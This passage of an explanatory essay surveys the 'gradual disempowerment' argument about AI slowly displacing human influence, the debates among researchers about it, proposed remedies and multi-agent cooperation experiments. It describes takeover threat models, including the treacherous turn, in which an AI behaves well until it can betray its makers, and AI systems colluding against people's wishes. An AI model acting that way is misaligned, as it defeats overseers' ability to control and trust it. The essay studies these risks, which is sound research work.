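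Critch now called the gradual route *industrial dehumanisation*. Industries that do not need healthy people, such as mining, manufacturing and computing, automate and come to trade mainly with each other, while those that look after people shrink in comparison. This is close to the production web, but his response had changed from wanting more research on bargaining in 2021 to building AI for healthcare in 2024. He hoped that industries devoted to human wellbeing could grow fast enough to stay important.

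Medicine is a sensible choice because a hospital, unlike a steel company, cannot stop serving people and still be what it is. But hospitals need someone to pay for treatment, and in most rich countries that money comes from wages, through taxes or insurance. If wages collapsed, the sector would depend on the state or on owners of capital, like everything else people need. An automated health service might also keep everyone well without giving them any say in the rest of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues would call relative disempowerment.

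### Who read the 2025 paper

Mowshowitz, who had tried for some time to make the same argument without much success, thought the paper was excellent. He called the problem "Phase 2". Phase 1 is solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse, and Phase 2 is finding an arrangement in which people still control the future when AI outclasses them at nearly everything. A commenter who liked his account worried that readers would assume the phases happen one after the other. The commenter pointed out that rivalry between states is already making Phase 1 harder, because some people who build AI see themselves as fighting for their country.

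The economist Tyler Cowen called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but was very far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also noted that one person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit individuals. He thought AI systems were no more likely to unite against people, since systems in China and America would hardly cooperate, and he expected checks and balances to last.

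Mowshowitz answered that the paper's argument does not require AI systems to unite, and that the word "collusion" does not appear in it. He thought Cowen was assuming that every AI system would have an owner controlling it. Mowshowitz expected many owners to let their systems run on their own because supervised systems would lose to unsupervised ones, and he proposed adding this as a seventh claim. The addition would help, because a reader who assumes every system has an attentive owner will look for a conspiracy to explain how people lose.

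Mowshowitz did not address the more interesting part of Cowen's remark. Societies do mostly leave powerless individuals alone, but whether they would still do so once people stop being useful depends on the reason. If it is decency or habit, people might remain safe. But powerless individuals may be safe because the same laws protect millions of others whom society needs, in which case that protection could weaken once society needs almost nobody.

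David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, took the argument to a general audience in May 2025 with a Guardian essay, *Better at everything: how AI could make human beings irrelevant*. That year 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, published a profile of gradual disempowerment as a problem to work on. The paper's acceptance at ICML that July gave the argument academic standing, though reviewers can accept a position paper because they think its view is worth debating, even if they disagree with it.

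Official reports discuss related dangers under other names. The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts from many countries under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes an "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a "passive" one, in which people stop exercising control because they trust the systems too much or cannot follow their decisions. It appeared in January 2025, the same month as *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two groups probably reached the idea independently. The 2026 edition has a section on risks to human autonomy, which covers individuals whose judgement weakens as they rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about what companies and governments will do once they no longer need that judgement.

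### What should the next researcher work on?

Critch wanted his stories to change what people studied. He expected large technology companies to try to control their AI systems anyway, because their profits depend on it. He therefore thought researchers could do more good by studying how companies and countries bargain. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to control their own systems.

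Critch had in mind fields such as *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which trains several AI systems together in a shared environment. Each system learns from its own rewards, and researchers watch whether the systems form alliances, overuse common resources or begin to develop a language. Another was *computational social choice*, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He thought that few people who studied such processes technically also thought technically about existential risk.

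Christiano was sceptical of most of this. He pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try to control their systems and fail, so more alignment research might still change the ending. He expected reasonably well-aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as people. If so, it would be more useful to study how existing people and institutions cooperate, and multi-agent learning would not be among his top research priorities. Critch agreed with much of this, but thought that technical ideas can also improve how people cooperate, and gave smart contracts as a modest example. Shulman expected aligned systems to do the multi-agent research themselves, and added that the more important coordination problems come earlier, between the humans developing AI.

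A simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that each doubling of the researchers in a field reduces the risk by the same amount. One more person in a field of *N* then contributes in proportion to

a / N

where *a* measures how much the field can help. If 300 people work on alignment and 10 on bargaining, the next bargaining researcher does more good unless *a* is at least 30 times higher for alignment. Critch's case rests on the small *N*. Christiano and Shulman can accept the numbers and reply that *a* is tiny for this type of bargaining research, since aligned systems may do it later.

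Critch also believed that alignment research has a hidden downside, because better alignment would lead companies to release systems earlier and start the race sooner. He thought companies release a system once it is reliable enough to give them an advantage, which is a much lower standard than being safe for the world. Christiano objected that companies in the production web adopt less aligned technology because it is more capable. They did not pursue the disagreement further, partly because companies' release decisions are mostly confidential.

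Another commenter argued that a slower takeoff greatly reduces the danger from a single misaligned system, because people have time to notice and correct it, but reduces the danger of multipolar failure much less. On this view, multipolar failure would be the larger share of the risk if takeoff were slow enough. The commenter also wanted Critch to show, before anyone treated the multi-agent problem as a separate field, why methods for aligning one system would not be enough.

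Shah leaned towards alignment but thought the choice mattered much less than which subject a given person finds more interesting. Critch strongly agreed. He complained that whenever he said alignment was not the most valuable area for additional work, people heard that they should stop working on it. Christiano replied that Critch's wording had come close to saying that. Critch said he did not want existing alignment researchers to switch unless the other subject appealed to them, and suggested that perhaps he should just ask people to encourage both.

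The same question came up after the 2025 paper, when a reader asked how to divide effort between gradual disempowerment and the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to betray its makers. One of the paper's authors answered that work on the treacherous turn was still underfunded, and that work on gradual disempowerment was much less ready to start. The two might also need different skills, so moving money or people from one to the other would not always help.

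The reader had a stronger doubt about starting early. If a small group in 1990 had foreseen the fake news and the erosion of democracy of around 2020, and had $100 million a year to prevent them, the reader found it hard to believe that it would have succeeded where millions of people failed once the problem was in front of them. The author did not answer this directly. The best answer is probably that an early start helps with things that are cheap and take a long time. In 1990 the group could have begun to record where people got their news, and thirty years of such data would have been useful to everyone who came later.

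### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues group their proposals into four kinds. Mowshowitz raised most of the difficulties listed in the table. He supports trying many of the measures but does not expect them to be enough.

| Aim | Proposals | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | Track AI's share of output and of major decisions. | A measurement does not tell anyone what to do about a decline. |
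| Limit AI's influence | Tax AI revenue progressively; require human oversight of key decisions; restrict what AI systems may own; encourage norms against unaccountable AI. | Nearly all income may come to depend on AI, and people can act as fronts for machines. |
| Strengthen human influence | Make democratic decisions faster and more representative; require AI output that people can understand; give people AI delegates; build tools for forecasting and bargaining. | People remain the slowest part of the process, and understandable output costs more. |
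| Align whole systems | Study how a society of people and machines can keep serving people. | Nobody has a method yet. |

Mowshowitz expects most required human oversight to become a formality, because an approver who cannot judge a decision adds little except delay. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every large loan. The bank's software recommends 500 loans a day, and the loan officer knows that its forecasts are better than hers. If she questions many of them, she slows the bank down and her manager replaces her with someone who questions fewer, while the bank continues to obey the law.

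The proposal for AI delegates would use AI rather than hold it back, giving each person a system that understands the issues, follows the negotiations and argues for that person's interests. It depends on the delegates being loyal and able to reach agreements with each other. It helps less if companies and governments can afford much better delegates than citizens can.

System-wide alignment is the most ambitious of the four. Suppose a farm, a bottling plant and a water company in the same valley each use software to buy water. Each system could serve its owner well while the river runs dry. The systems are already aligned with their owners, so the remaining work is to set a goal for the whole valley, such as a minimum river level, and to find rules that maintain it as the participants change. Fishing and irrigation communities have kept such rules for centuries, but their members knew one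 another. Kulveit and colleagues suggest borrowing from ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems, though they admit that they lack a convincing picture of what a good outcome would look like.

Measurement may be the most useful remedy to begin with. It needs no agreement between rivals, and a statistical office can start without knowing which theory is correct. It would also make the other remedies work better. For example, a law that takes effect when human approval falls below some level requires somebody to count approvals.

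Mowshowitz's broadest objection was that limits on the use of AI would be much harder to agree on than a pause in development, which people have not managed either. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, but limiting use involves every company and government that might gain from it. He thought asking an aligned AI for a solution could be a reasonable fallback, but that people might first take steps they could not undo, such as giving everyone access to extremely capable systems.

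### Projects since 2025

Raymond Douglas, another of the paper's authors, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* in May 2025, because many readers had asked what they could do. He presented its list of rough ideas as a starting point for people who wanted to join in. In July 2025 several of the authors helped to run a workshop in Vancouver, alongside ICML, called *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria: Are there any good ones?* A second workshop, on economics, culture and governance after AGI, followed in San Diego that December. The question in the first workshop's title is still open. Most writing on the subject describes how a society could go wrong, and it is much harder to describe a stable society in which people no longer do necessary work but still have a say.

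Research on how multiple AI systems interact has also grown. Critch predicted in 2021 that researchers who care about existential risk would neglect the subject for another three to five years. This was slightly too pessimistic, since the Cooperative AI Foundation started that same year with $15 million for such work. Its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination (systems with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (their goals differ), and collusion (they cooperate when people do not want them to). The production web combines conflict between companies with cooperation that harms everyone outside them.

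Some researchers have made the argument more precise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, for example, uses a numerical scale of influence. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) takes up the system-wide remedy. It proposes aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them, using richer descriptions of what people value than clicks, purchases or votes provide. These papers offer definitions and proposals but do not yet include data on whether people are losing influence.

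The nearest thing to such data comes from narrower studies, such as those by Sharma and colleagues on conversations with Claude and by He and colleagues on code review. Supporting the argument about societal systems would require following a whole industry or country over time, which neither study did.

Experiments bear more directly on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together, which a co-author of the 2025 paper called the empirical crux. A reader had suggested that obedient AI, acting as an extension of each user, would solve gradual disempowerment. The co-author was unsure and said it depended on this question. Smarter diplomats might end an arms race, or they might find cleverer threats and trust each other less.

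Piatti and colleagues tested a small version of this kind of failure in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). They gave groups of language models a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish, and let them talk and decide each month how much to take. Nearly all the models ruined the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. More capable models did better, and so did models prompted to ask what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

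*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, struggled to cooperate, while some older models cooperated consistently. The models played a game in which each player could contribute to a common fund or benefit from others' contributions without adding to it, and could choose to join a group that punished free riders.

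Both experiments used models that are now old, and games in which nobody could go bankrupt or hire a better negotiator. They also tested how models behave when they play for themselves, but a delegate would answer to someone with a stake in the result. A closer test would give each model a human client with real money at risk, let clients replace delegates that lost them money, and run the game with successive generations of models. If clients kept replacing the delegates that held back, the experiment would reproduce the pressure on the boards in Critch's story, and researchers could vary that pressure.
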